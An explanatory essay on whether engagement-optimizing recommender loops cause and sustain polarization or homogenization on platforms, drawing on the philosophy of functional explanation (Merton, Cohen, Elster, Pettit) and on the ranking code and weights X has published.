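# Engagement-optimization loops and the functional explanation of polarization and homogenization on platforms

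## What is being explained, and what a function is

Engagement optimization means choosing what people see online by predicting what they will react to. Social networks, video sites, shops and music services all use it in some form. Critics say that it divides people, or that it leads them all to watch and buy the same things. Many also say that platforms stay polarized, or stay uniform, because polarization or uniformity keeps people engaged. This is a functional explanation, which explains why something exists or persists by citing one of its own effects. Testing it requires experiments on feeds and a careful account of how an effect could explain its own cause.

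The claim often appears as a cycle. In Stuff's *The world wide web was meant to unite us* (2025), divisive and emotional posts draw likes, shares and comments, platforms show those posts to more people, and the extra engagement brings in advertising money. The Shorenstein Center's *Social media is designed to create strong emotions* gives a shorter version, in which algorithms boost anger because anger increases clicks and clicks increase profits. In CBS News' *Social media's role in America's polarized political climate*, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that people are tribal by nature and that the technology inflames this tribalism.

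The Shorenstein Center's line is about why software promotes certain posts, while Haidt's remark is about what happens to the people who read them. Neither explains why a population, once divided, would stay divided. For that, the division itself would have to have effects that sustain it.

### The loop and its patterns

A recommender system, or ranker, is the software that chooses and orders the items each user sees. Engagement means the user reactions that a platform measures, such as clicks, likes, shares, replies and time spent. Someone decides how much each reaction counts, and the weights can be unequal. Stuff cites a 2021 Washington Post report that Facebook's ranking algorithm once counted an emoji reaction, including anger, as five likes.

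The engagement loop is the cycle in which a ranker shows items, the platform records people's reactions and trains the ranker on them, and the ranker orders the next batch. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, define it by two causal links: people's choices supply the training data, and the ranker's output influences their next choices. Most of the data is implicit. People rarely rate a song, but the service records that they played it.

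A platform-level pattern is a property of the whole body of users or content. Polarization, for example, is a distance between two camps, so even a long list of users who are angry or hold extreme opinions is not evidence of it.

### Kinds of polarization

*Political polarization and mental wellbeing* (Mahir, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lists six kinds of political polarization. Two matter most for the claim about platforms. Ideological polarization is a divergence in beliefs and policy positions. Affective polarization is the gap between people's warmth towards their own political side and towards the other.

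Survey researchers usually measure affective polarization with a "feeling thermometer". As Good Authority's *Americans' views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) explains, the American National Election Study asks people to rate each party from 0 to 100, with ratings above 50 meaning warmth. Someone who gives 75 to their own party and 20 to the other has a gap of 55. The average gap in that study grew from 24 degrees in 1980 to 51 in 2020, mostly because people came to dislike the other party more, and it grew again in 2024. The series starts long before social media, so engagement ranking cannot fully explain American affective polarization.

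Affective and ideological polarization do not always go together. *Towards global equity in political polarization research* (2025) reports survey evidence from 53 countries that high affective polarization is associated with democratic backsliding, while high ideological polarization is not. Ideological polarization can also jump for reasons unrelated to feeds. According to the same paper, its measured level in New Zealand doubled when the country moved to proportional representation in 1993. Researchers still dispute whether policy differences drive partisan dislike in the United States.

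Divisive content in feeds is another separate outcome. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* describes a February 2023 experiment with 806 American Twitter users, who took part a total of 1,730 times. Each time, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown the person, and the first ten from a feed of the latest posts by accounts the person followed. This design works well for measuring what an algorithm shows people, but it doesn't by itself measure how the posts affect readers over months. Readers' attitudes could stay the same even if their feeds filled with insults.

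A ranker could also change how divided readers believe other people are. Mahir and colleagues call this perceived polarization, and note that people systematically overestimate partisan divides. A ranker that favoured the loudest partisans might widen the perceived gap without changing the real one.

### Kinds of homogenization

The claim that "everyone is consuming the same thing" is just as ambiguous. In the strict sense, homogenization means that what different users consume becomes more similar. People also use the word when each person's own consumption narrows, or when total demand concentrates on a few items.

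Barlacchi and colleagues measure similarity with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two users have both consumed divided by the number at least one of them has consumed. It runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical histories), and they average it over all pairs of users. This average doesn't show whether users are split into camps. Take 100 users in two camps of 50, where members of a camp have identical histories and the camps share nothing. Of the 4,950 pairs, 2,450 score 1 and the rest score 0, so the average is just under 0.5. A population with no camps gets about the same average if, for any two users, about half of the items either has consumed were consumed by both.

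They measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every item gets an equal share of consumption and approaches 1 when one item gets nearly all of it. Concentration can grow without users becoming more alike. For example, in their simulations on data from the music service Last.fm, the top tracks gained plays almost entirely from people who already listened to them.

They also compute a Gini coefficient for each user as a measure of individual diversity. The formula compares only the items a person has already consumed, so it shows how evenly people spread their attention but is a poor measure of how widely they explore. A listener who plays two artists equally often and never tries a third counts as perfectly diverse.

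Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, handle breadth more directly. They place each item's genre at a point on a line and compute, for every user, the mean and the variance of the genres consumed. The variance of the users' means is inter-user diversity. The average of the users' variances is intra-user diversity. They then define a filter bubble, the condition in which people with different tastes consume different things, by a ratio:

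filter bubble effect = inter-user diversity / intra-user diversity

If jazz fans hear only jazz and metal fans hear only metal, the ratio is high. If everyone hears the same few hits from one genre, both quantities are low, and Anwar and colleagues count this as strong homogenization. If everyone samples everything, the users' means again coincide, but nobody's listening is narrow. So a ranker could narrow each person's consumption while making people less alike. Anyone who says that platforms "homogenize" should therefore say which quantity changed.

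### How an effect could explain its cause

Even if the pattern is clear, the functional claim faces a problem of timing. Justin Garson, a philosopher of biology, illustrates it in *The Strangeness of Functions* with the hypothesis that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. A zebra must have stripes before they can deter flies, so the deterring seems to come too late to explain the stripes. Polarization raises the same problem, because a public must be divided before its division can hold anyone's attention.

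Social scientists have long offered explanations of this form. *Functional explanation and evolutionary social science* gives two famous examples: Durkheim explained the division of labour by the solidarity it creates, and Marx explained the state by what it does for the ruling class. Kincaid (1990), in *Assessing Functional Explanations in the Social Sciences*, found no consensus among social scientists or philosophers about when such explanations are legitimate.

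Some functional explanations are plainly bad. Teaching notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Discussion Issues on Functional Explanations*, include the suggestion that heavy snow is common in northern Wisconsin because cross-country skiing needs it. Snow does make skiing possible, but skiing does nothing to cause the snow. The same notes treat as persuasive G. A. Cohen's example that shoe factories operate on a large scale because of the economies that large scale brings. It is easy to imagine how those economies could lead to large-scale production, since owners might notice the savings or small factories might go out of business.

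*The Strangeness of Functions* quotes a more general complaint from the philosopher Carl Hempel, that citing what an item does gives no adequate grounds for expecting that item "rather than one of its alternatives". The complaint applies strongly to platforms, because a company that depends on attention can get it from football, gossip, cooking videos or pictures of dogs. Its need for engagement does not, on its own, explain why it ended up with political hostility.

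An effect can legitimately explain the presence of its cause in at least two ways. One is through people who know about the effect and act on that knowledge. Zoos in southern California rescued the condor from extinction because condors are magnificent and good at scavenging, so those qualities help explain why there are condors today. This requires no backward causation, since people knew what condors were like before they acted. Similarly, if executives saw that division raised revenue and protected it for that reason, their beliefs would connect the revenue to the persistence of division.

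The other way is selection, and the standard example is the heart. A heart pumps blood and makes a sound. Hearts exist now because past hearts pumped blood, which helped the animals that had them survive and reproduce. On the selected effects theory, which Garson defends, pumping is therefore the heart's function, and the sound is a side effect because it played no part in that history. A selected effect is one that explains why its bearer (the thing that has the function) was reproduced or retained when alternatives were not.

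Only their history distinguishes the heart's function, pumping, from the sound it makes. Each beat produces both, so the sound is as regular as the pumping, and it is also useful to anyone with a stethoscope. Defining function by history also allows for malfunction, because a heart in cardiac arrest still has the function of pumping even though it cannot perform it.

People also use "function" more loosely, for whatever a part now contributes to a capacity of the system that contains it. Philosophers call this a causal-role function. In *Teleology* (2024), Tugby borrows Garson's way of distinguishing the two senses, in which a selected effect answers "why is it there?" and a causal role answers "what does it do?" An analyst who says that outrage contributes to a platform's revenue has answered only the second question, and may be right without having explained why the outrage persists.

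### Two questions about function

Tugby quotes an early definition from 1973 by the philosopher Larry Wright, which says that the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. The definition is useful here because applying it requires choosing what X stands for.

If X is polarization and Z is engagement, polarization is the bearer, and the question is whether it has a function. A positive answer would explain why a public stays divided. It would require evidence that divided publics hold attention better than less divided ones, and that holding attention helps keep them divided.

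If X is the ranker and Z is polarization, the question is whether the ranker's function is to polarize people. Polarization is only the effect here, and a positive answer would explain why a certain kind of software is in use. To answer the question, we need to know from the software's history whether engineers kept this ranker over its rivals because it divided people or because it raised engagement.

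Whether a ranker has the function of polarizing and whether polarization sustains itself are easily confused questions, but answering one does not settle the other. Imagine that a company tests two rankers and keeps the one that gets more clicks, without ever looking at political attitudes, and that this ranker also polarizes people. Polarization would then be a side effect, roughly as the heart's sound is a side effect of pumping blood, even if it happened every time. The resulting division might or might not sustain itself. A divided public could also stay divided because division draws attention, under a ranker that nobody chose for its divisiveness.

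Garson adds that functions in the biological sense belong to features of a system, not to the system as a whole. For example, flying in a V may have a function for a flock of geese, but the flock itself has none. Polarization meets this condition because it is a feature of a body of users. The ranker is a harder case because it is an artifact, and Garson thinks artifacts get their functions differently, from the people who design and use them.

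### Three claims of rising strength

The popular claim runs together at least three others:

- Production: the engagement loop produces the pattern.
- Maintenance: the pattern's own effects help to sustain it.
- Selection: the pattern lasted or spread, when alternatives did not, because of those effects.

The claim that engagement-driven ranking produces polarization is an ordinary causal claim, and models can show that it is at least possible. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) formalizes one way that personalized, engagement-driven ranking can amplify an audience's polarization. In a simulation from *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), opinions move to the extremes when the ranker ignores diversity. With a diversity setting of 0.2, they fluctuate instead and the gap between groups shrinks. But the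 simulated users engage only with content that matches their opinions, while real people, as the paper acknowledges, also engage with posts that offend or enrage them. The popular story is mostly about those posts, so the simulation supports it only indirectly.

Maintenance requires more than production. AcaWiki's summary of Kincaid's paper splits a functional explanation into two premises: the practice has the effect, and the practice persists because of that effect. For platforms, this means that division must raise engagement, and that the engagement must in turn help keep people divided. This is the feedback condition, which the social theorist Jon Elster made central to his account of functional explanation. A loop can produce polarization that does not sustain itself. Suppose that a ranker makes people hostile, and that hostile people get tired of the platform and log off. The polarization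 produced by the loop would then have effects that reduce it.

A claim of selection is stronger still, because a thing can sustain itself without having been selected. The heat of a candle flame melts the wax that feeds it, yet Garson lists candle flames among the things that have no functions. The flame has no population of rivals that it outlasted because of its heat. The selection claim about platforms needs such rivals, perhaps calmer communities or less divisive feeds that disappeared because they held less attention. Garson's version of the theory makes this requirement easier to meet because it accepts differential retention, in which some members of a population last longer than others because of what they do, without any copying. A theory that required copying would be hard to apply to a divided public, which does not reproduce.

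## The demand for a feedback mechanism

The maintenance claim depends on the feedback condition, which requires a path from engagement back to division. Social theorists have long disagreed about whether someone offering a functional explanation must describe that path or may rely on indirect evidence that it exists.

### From latent functions to causal loops

The sociologist Robert Merton wanted his colleagues to stop confusing people's motives with the results of their actions. *Manifest and Latent Functions* (Merton, 1957) defines a manifest function as a consequence that helps a person, group or society to adapt and that the participants intended. A latent function also helps, but nobody intended or recognized it. His best-known example is the rain ceremony of the Hopi, a Native American people. The ceremony doesn't produce rain, but it gathers scattered people for a common activity,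 which may strengthen their identity as a group. Merton objected that dismissing the ceremony as superstition is name-calling and explains nothing.

Another of Merton's examples is closer to political hostility. He quotes the philosopher George Herbert Mead, who wrote in 1918 that hostility towards lawbreakers unites a community in "the emotional solidarity of aggression". One could easily write a similar account of a partisan camp, in which hating the other side binds the members together even though few of them hate for that reason.

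Neither example includes a path from the effect back to its cause. Group feeling may well result from the ceremony, but to explain why the Hopi keep holding it, we need to know how the feeling leads to the next ceremony. People who feel they belong may be more likely to turn up again, or groups without such ceremonies may have fallen apart. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa (2025), in *How to Make a Functionalist Argument*, credit Merton with seeing that we can't infer a structure's origin from its consequences. He also denied that the parts of a society are irreplaceable, which is close to Hempel's objection about alternatives.

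Arthur Stinchcombe, another sociologist, defined a functional explanation as one in which the consequences of an arrangement are an essential part of its causes. Williams (2004), in *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9*, a set of annotated graduate seminar papers, quotes his view that many social, psychological and biological processes can supply this "reverse causal link". On this definition, functional explanations are a kind of causal explanation, and researchers can test them against the facts like any other.

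Stinchcombe's model includes what he called a homeostatic variable, a quantity that stays roughly steady despite disturbances. When our body temperature drops, for example, we shiver, which warms us up again. If engagement were the homeostatic variable on a platform, a fall in engagement (say, because a rival app drew users away) should set off something that makes people more divided, and this pressure toward division should ease once engagement recovered.

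In the popular picture of the engagement loop, division raises engagement, which produces more division, and so on. This is positive feedback, whereas Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa describe Stinchcombe's structure as error correction, or negative feedback. Positive feedback could explain why division grows, but not, without some further assumption, why it would settle at a certain level.

### Cohen's consequence laws

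G. A. Cohen, the philosopher whose shoe factories appeared earlier, defended functional explanation because he thought that Marx's theory of history depended on it. He held that we can have good grounds for such an explanation before we know the mechanism. In his account, the explanation rests on a consequence law, which has one conditional inside another:

If (X would bring about Y), then X comes about.

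The part in brackets describes a disposition, which can exist before X does, and this deals with the problem of timing. Large factories would have been cheaper to run even before anyone built one, so that fact could explain why people built them. For platforms, the law would be roughly that if dividing a public would raise engagement, the public becomes divided.

Cohen separated the question of why from the question of how. In a passage that Williams quotes, he allows that a species of giraffe may have developed long necks because they were useful for its diet. This gives a reason for the necks but doesn't explain how their usefulness led to them. To support the claim, Cohen would look for "consonant and discrepant parallel instances", similar cases that fit the proposed law or conflict with it. A researcher who took this approach to platforms would not need to know what any engineer did,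 and would instead examine many publics, identify those in which division would raise engagement, and check whether they were the ones that became divided.

This method's weakness is that a third factor could produce the same correlation. Suppose a close election makes people quick to react to hostile posts and also makes them dislike the other party. The publics where division increases engagement would then be the divided ones, even if that increase had no influence on anyone. The Italian article *Spiegazione funzionale e meccanismi sociali* makes the related criticism that Cohen worked out his law-based model in detail but neglected the problem of gathering adequate evidence for it.

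In one exchange in the seminar papers, a student recalls a study, cited in a cereal commercial, which found that children who ate breakfast did better at school, and objects that social class accounted for the difference. The instructor replies that the finding wouldn't be a functional explanation even if breakfast did help. Someone giving a functional explanation would have to claim that children eat breakfast because it improves their schoolwork, and show how good marks lead to more breakfasts.

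### Elster's five conditions

Jon Elster complained that social scientists tended to show that a practice had a useful effect and then write as if the feedback from that effect to the practice followed automatically. In 1979 he set out five conditions that a pattern must meet for its function to explain it, and he repeated them almost word for word in 1983. Ylikoski (2001), in *Interest explanation in action*, quotes the 1979 version and reports that Elster took the first four conditions from Merton and the fifth from Stinchcombe. The table applies the five conditions with polarization as X, engagement as Y and the company as Z.

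| Elster's condition | Applied to a platform | Once the company understands the link |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Y is an effect of X | Division makes people react more than they otherwise would | Can still hold |
| 2. Y benefits Z | The company gains from the extra reactions | Can still hold |
| 3. Those who produce X do not intend Y | Those who divide people are not trying to raise engagement | Fails if the company now divides people to raise engagement |
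| 4. Those in Z do not recognize Y, or at least do not recognize that X causes it | Nobody at the company knows that division raises engagement | Fails |
| 5. Y maintains X through a causal loop that passes through Z | The extra engagement leads the company to do something that keeps people divided | Can still hold |

Experiments and measurements can settle conditions 1, 2 and 5. Conditions 3 and 4 are also factual, but they concern what people intended and knew, so the evidence would come from documents and testimony.

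Condition 2 is stronger than it looks, because Elster defined a benefit as a local maximum of something that the people in Z always want more of. Taken literally, engagement would have to fall if the public became either slightly more or slightly less divided. Ylikoski considers this too demanding. Evolutionary biologists explain why one variant did better than the others that existed, and he sees no reason to ask more of social scientists. On his view, it would be enough to show that division held attention better than the calmer alternatives that existed, even if some untried feed would hold it better.

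A functional explanation also probably doesn't require that anyone benefit. Cohen imagined an air force devoted to suicide flights. The flights inspire reckless young people, who enlist and fly more of them, so the practice continues even though it may benefit nobody. Similarly, on a platform that made no money from hostility, hostile posts might provoke hostile replies, which provoke more, even as advertisers leave. That loop would run through the users, so showing that the company gains nothing wouldn't rule out every functional explanation of polarization.

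With the company as Z, condition 5 requires the feedback loop to pass through the company or its software. Engineers might see high engagement and leave the ranking rules alone, or the ranker might retrain on the reactions with no engineer involved. Elster wanted researchers to show this step in each case. One of the seminar papers recounts his complaint about Marxists who didn't. They could read any state action as serving the individual capitalist, or the capitalist class if the action restrained the individual, or "Capital" if it went against the class. Critics of platforms can fall into the same habit. If they say that a company promotes angry posts to gain engagement, and suppresses them to protect engagement in the long run by keeping users from leaving, then neither action is evidence for their theory.

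Another problem with the appeal to the long run is that a functional loop cannot sustain actions that bring a loss now and a gain later, as Elster (1984) argues in *Ulysses and the Sirens*. If the state survives through its effects on the capitalist class, actions that hurt the class in the short term should weaken or change the state before any benefit arrives. Only people who foresee the benefit can wait for it. So anyone who thinks that division drives users away this year but benefits the platform in five years has to show that executives planned it.

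### When the company finds out

Conditions 3 and 4 fit platforms badly even before anyone learns about the effects of polarization. An engagement-driven company constantly measures engagement and tries to raise it, so it certainly recognizes Y. Condition 4 can be met only through its second half, since people at the company may know that engagement rose without knowing that division raised it.

Condition 3 has no such exception, and whether it holds depends on who produces the polarization. Politicians and ordinary users mostly aren't trying to raise a company's engagement figures, but the engineers who tune the ranker are. If those engineers count among the producers of polarization, condition 3 fails even if they have never thought about polarization. Ylikoski considers an amended version, in which the actors do not intend to bring about Y through X. That fits an ignorant company much better,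 because its engineers want engagement but aren't trying to get it through division.

Now suppose they learn from an internal study that division raises engagement. Condition 4 then fails, and a previously valid explanation becomes invalid by Elster's criteria, even though the users, the ranker and the clicks have not changed. This is a strange result, and Ylikoski takes it as a reason to drop the condition.

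He illustrates the point with the political scientist Morris Fiorina's account of why the American federal bureaucracy grew. As government bureaus grow, more citizens have trouble with them and ask their members of Congress for help. Members win votes by helping, but the work distracts them from legislation and oversight, so they leave more decisions to the bureaus, which grow further. This loop works even if the members don't know about it. If they discover and exploit it, the bureaucracy may grow faster, but the same loop is at work. Without it, they couldn't improve their chances of reelection this way.

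A footnote of Ylikoski's points to a limit in the comparison with platforms. He assumes that members of Congress won't act against the mechanism, because electoral competition stops them. A company may have more freedom. If it learned of the link, it could accept lower engagement and make the feed calmer, which would break the loop through the company. This fits Ylikoski's view that knowledge can matter only through what people do with it.

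Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa are blunter and call the insistence on latent functions "an enormous mistake". They argue that very few recurring social phenomena have consequences that nobody involved intends or recognizes. The requirement also protects weak theories, because a benefit that nobody can see is hard to disprove, and theorists who posit one can easily go on to posit hidden agendas. They say this led a generation of sociologists to regard functional explanations as akin to conspiracy theories.

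Elster's list also leaves out a middle case. Jackson (2002), in *Functional explanation in economics*, distinguishes functions that people intend from the start, functions they never notice, and functions they discover later and then preserve on purpose. A company that adopted a divisive ranking rule by accident, learned why it worked and kept it would be an example of the last case.

How the company chooses matters more than whether it knows. In one of Elster's examples, scientists propose the projects they would have pursued anyway, the Department of Defense funds the ones it likes, and the resulting body of research suits the military although no scientist intended that. Ylikoski classes this as an intentional explanation because the department chooses projects by the results it expects. He reserves functional explanation for cases explained by actual results. The two can overlap when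 people observe an actual result and act on it. By this standard, a company chooses by actual results if it tries two ranking rules on real users and keeps the one with more clicks, and by expected results if it promotes hostile posts because a consultant predicts that they will do well.

### How much mechanism is enough?

With conditions 2, 3 and 4 gone or weakened, a functional explanation depends mostly on condition 5, the demand for a feedback mechanism. Even Ylikoski, who rejects much of Elster's list, keeps this condition. He objects only that Elster was stricter with sociologists than with biologists. Elster let biologists assume a feedback mechanism, because the theory of natural selection guarantees that there is one even when nobody can trace it. But natural selection doesn't explain every trait, so a biologist who says that a trait exists because of its effect also has to support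 that claim.

Kincaid answers Elster by considering how to test functional claims. He thinks much functionalism is bad science in practice, but not in principle. According to AcaWiki, he suggests borrowing a method from biologists, who check whether a trait appears in the environments where it would be useful. He also proposes working out which trait would best solve a problem set by the environment, arguing that selection would establish that trait, and comparing it with the trait actually found. On platforms, researchers could check whether publics stay divided longer on services that depend on advertising than on those that depend on subscriptions. They would have to allow for the possibility that quarrelsome people prefer the free services.

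Using such comparisons to test a functional explanation raises a difficulty that doesn't arise for ordinary causal claims. *Mechanisms and Functional Hypotheses in Social Science* traces it to the connection between functional explanations and second-order causal claims, which are claims about what a causal relation itself causes. "Division raises engagement" is a first-order claim. The functional explanation adds that division persists because it raises engagement. To test that addition by comparison, a researcher needs some publics in which division raises engagement and some in which it doesn't, and the two groups must otherwise be alike. Such groups are hard to find, and comparing divided publics with undivided ones wouldn't test the addition. The paper argues that knowledge of mechanisms can resolve the difficulty, so Elster was right that mechanisms have a special role here.

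It doesn't follow that the mechanism must consist of individuals dealing with one another, and the same paper denies that it must. This matters for platforms because one link in the engagement loop is software being retrained on a log of clicks. Elster preferred explanations that start from individuals, and objected that functional explanation commits those who use it to believing in strange collective beings with purposes of their own. Schwartz (1993), in *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism*, replies that this objection works only on an implausible version of individualism that would do away with social phenomena altogether. A loop through a company needs employees, software and users, but not a platform that wants people to be divided.

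Elster thought that explaining something means finding its mechanism, and concluded that functional explanations in social science usually fail. Schwartz accepts the premise but thinks it gives functional explanation a better defence than Cohen's laws do. If someone can trace the path from engagement back to division, the explanation is sound even without a law that covers all publics. This approach seems more promising for platforms. Only a few are very large, and they change their ranking rules often, so a law about them would rest on a handful of cases. But their engineers can alter a single link in the causal chain and observe the effect, which researchers studying the Hopi could never do.

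### A pattern that would come back

So far the question has been whether engagement has actually kept people divided. The philosopher Philip Pettit suggested that a pattern's effect can explain the pattern even if only other causes have maintained it so far. In what he called virtual selection, the effect explains why the pattern would recover if something disturbed it.

In mild weather, a thermostat may not switch the heating on for weeks. The heating then doesn't explain why the room is warm, only why it will stay warm if the weather turns cold. Similarly, elections, habit and cable news might keep a public divided for years. Suppose a platform company then introduces a calmer feed, people become less hostile, engagement drops, and the engineers reverse the change. If the hostility returned as a result, its effect on engagement would explain why it returned, but not why the public was divided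 in the years before.

In *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control*, Hindriks (2021) describes how Pettit makes a similar distinction for social institutions, where rules explain why regular behaviour persists and self-interest explains why it is resilient. Hindriks argues that the available evidence does not support such a neat split. For polarization, the claim about resilience needs its own evidence. When engagement falls, someone or something must be ready to respond in a way that restores polarization as well as engagement. If a company could win its audience back with football content instead, it would not have this reserve mechanism.

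Ylikoski treats the counterfactual "if X did not produce Y, X would not be there" as central to functional explanation. This suggests a test, which is to change the effect, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the pattern weakens. The test could compare two similar groups of users who are equally divided and start with the same feed. For one group, the platform stops giving any credit for the extra reactions that division produces, both when it retrains the ranker and when its engineers compare results. For the other group, nothing changes. If the extra engagement is helping to keep people divided, the first group should slowly become less divided than the second.

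Removing hostile posts and finding that readers feel more warmly towards the other party bears on the production claim, because the experiment changes a possible cause of division. A test of maintenance would leave the posts in place and stop rewarding the ranking system for clicks that division produces. The feed would change only if that reward had been shaping it. This test would be difficult to run because click data doesn't show why people clicked, so researchers would have to estimate how many clicks division had produced.

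If the two groups stayed equally divided, the reward would not have been sustaining the division during the experiment, but it might still restore the division after a disturbance, as Pettit suggests. To test this, the researchers would also have to disturb the pattern. They could temporarily reduce hostility in both groups, return them to the ordinary feed with the reward still missing for one group, and see whether hostility came back only where it was rewarded.

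## How an engagement loop runs

A click can change the next feed a person sees, the model that ranks the feed, the result of a test between two models and, over time, the goal that managers set. To stop rewarding the ranker for clicks that division produces, engineers would have to know that clicks act as a reward at each of these points.

X, formerly Twitter, has disclosed these steps in unusual detail. It published much of its ranking code in 2023, a major update in 2025 and a newer system in 2026. The account below mostly follows the documentation X (2026) issued with its May release.

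### One pass through the loop

When someone opens the "For You" feed, the system gathers candidate posts in two ways. It takes recent posts by accounts the person follows from a store, and it searches everyone else's posts for ones that fit the person's past engagement. The search turns that engagement and each post into lists of numbers, then picks the posts whose numbers match best. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) puts the number of candidates at about 1,700 in the 2025 version. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen and posts by accounts they have blocked.

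Next, a neural network uses the person's engagement history to estimate how likely they are to react to each candidate post in each of 15 ways. Eleven are signs of interest, such as liking, replying, reposting, following the author or just lingering on the post. The other four are signs of annoyance: marking the post "not interested", reporting it, and muting or blocking its author. X says it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature", so engineers no longer specify which properties of a post matter. If political insults rank highly for someone, it is probably because their past reactions suggest they will react to insults again.

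The system then combines the estimates into one score:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅ = Σ wₖpₖ

Here pₖ is the predicted probability of reaction k, and wₖ is its weight, the number of points that reaction is worth. Signs of annoyance have negative weights. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish the probability, a forecast that can be right or wrong, from the weight, which is the platform's judgment of what a reaction is worth.

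The network scores each post independently of the other candidates. The system adds variety only afterwards, by lowering the scores of further posts by the same author. It also adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the person doesn't follow, then sorts the candidates and shows the top ones.

As the person scrolls, the platform logs their reactions, so the log covers only posts that the system showed them. If the network's estimate of someone's interest in gardening is too low, the system will rarely show them gardening posts, and the log will contain little to correct the error.

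Finally, the platform retrains the network, adjusting its parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) so that its predictions fit the logged reactions better. This step optimizes for accuracy, so correctly predicting that someone will ignore a post counts as much as correctly predicting a click. The sorting step is what favours engagement, because it puts the posts with the highest predicted reactions on top. Some rankers also account for how a post will affect a user's later behaviour, but the system described in X's documentation estimates reactions to one post at a time.

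Companies care about revenue and returning users, but the formula includes neither. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that nobody has a good way to measure how showing one post rather than another affects these long-term goals. Reactions arrive immediately and for every post, so platforms use them as a proxy.

### Two posts and one weight

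Suppose the system has two candidate posts for a reader, a jab at a politician and a photo of a dog. The reader will probably like the photo but is more likely to reply to the jab.

In 2023, Twitter's weights were 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply. Li and Gao report that X had cut the reply weight to 5 by August 2026. The like and repost weights had barely changed, according to the figures in Hutchinson (2026), *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*. This table combines real weights with invented probabilities.

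| Post | Like | Repost | Reply | Score, reply weight 13.5 | Score, reply weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jab at a politician | 10% | 2% | 4% | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| Photo of a dog | 40% | 4% | 1% | 0.375 | 0.29 |

With the 2023 weights, the jab scores (0.5 × 0.10) + (1 × 0.02) + (13.5 × 0.04) = 0.61 and comes first. If the reply weight is 5 instead, with the same reader and the same forecasts from the network, the jab's last term shrinks from 0.54 to 0.20 and the photo comes first. The order flips at a reply weight of about 5.7.

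The May 2026 list of predicted reactions has a single entry for replies, so a furious reply raises a post's score as much as a friendly one. Annoyance lowers the score only if the reader is likely to mute, block, report or mark the post "not interested". *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Peter Mick, an X user who goes through each code release with an AI model's help, puts the August weight for "not interested" at −43.2. If he is right, a 1% chance of that response lowers a post's score by 0.43 points, more than either post in the example scored under the August weights.

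Because the score is a sum, a post can make up for a lack of one reaction with more of another. One reply was worth 27 likes at the 2023 weights and ten at the August 2026 weights. Li and Gao think this substitution matters more than the exact weights. They rebuilt the 2023 ranker in a simulation, calibrated it with tweets about the 2024 American election, and looked at the exposure of posts that link to unreliable websites. Changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of those posts, and sometimes increased it. A rule that held a post back unless the ranker predicted enough replies and quotes did reduce it. So a new weight can reverse the order of two posts in one feed without much changing which kinds of post do well overall.

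Published code is also incomplete evidence of what a platform does. Bekavac and Mayer traced the 2025 code backwards from the finished feed and found 13 points where it depended on something X had not released, such as a model, a list of labels or a setting. For example, the code multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow by 0.75, but a setting stored elsewhere can override that number. X has since published more of its weights, but outsiders still can't confirm that X runs the code it published.

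### Four timescales

People often say that "the algorithm learned" to promote hostility. This could refer to changes at any of four speeds. Different things vary and survive at each speed.

| Timescale | What varies | What stays the same | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single feed | The posts and their order | The network and the weights | A record of the reactions |
| Retraining | The network's parameters | The weights and the list of reactions | Parameters that predict the logged reactions better |
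| A/B test | Whole rankers, or parts of them | The measure of success | The version that does better on that measure |
| Change of objective | The measure of success | The company's broader aims | Whatever managers decide to keep |

The fastest adaptation requires no training. The network takes the person's recent history as an input, so a burst of replies to political posts can change the next feed while the network's parameters stay the same.

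Retraining spreads the effect to other people. The platform adjusts the network's parameters to fit millions of reactions, so one group's habits affect the predictions for everyone with a similar history. Here "the algorithm learned" means the network has become better at predicting who will react to hostile posts.

In an A/B test, engineers give one random group of users the current ranker and another group a modified one, and compare the results. The *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) describes two such tests on TikTok of a new way to gather candidate videos. The first version raised engagement with the type of content it targeted by 2.38%. The second version, tested against the first, raised it by another 1.77% and raised general engagement by 0.0111%. TikTok's tests can evidently detect very small gains, and a company that keeps each successful change can accumulate them.

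Of the four, the A/B test looks most like selection, because it has rivals and a rule for choosing between them. But the rivals are rankers, and if the rule is based only on engagement, any polarization the winner causes is a side effect.

Managers can change the measure. According to Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them until 2012, then switched to expected watch time because the old measure had encouraged clickbait thumbnails. Facebook changed the weights of its reactions in 2018. In October 2026, Musk announced that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading a post, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). After a change like this, a ranker that lost an earlier A/B test might win a new one.

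Weights can change on more than one timescale, because engineers can test a new weight like any other component or managers can simply impose it. Platforms adjust them often. Twitter revised its published table of weights soon after the 2023 release, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* Mick lists five successive values for "not interested" between August and December 2026: −43.2, −47.52, −52.272, −53.07 and −55.72. The first two changes each increase the penalty by exactly 10%, which looks more like people choosing values by hand, and perhaps checking the effect each time, than fitting them to data.

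### Creators copy what works

The supply of posts changes too, because creators notice what does well. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan cites evidence that American politicians became less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. He also suggests that videos under 15 seconds dominate TikTok because viewers are more likely to finish them, and finishing a video counts heavily in its ranking.

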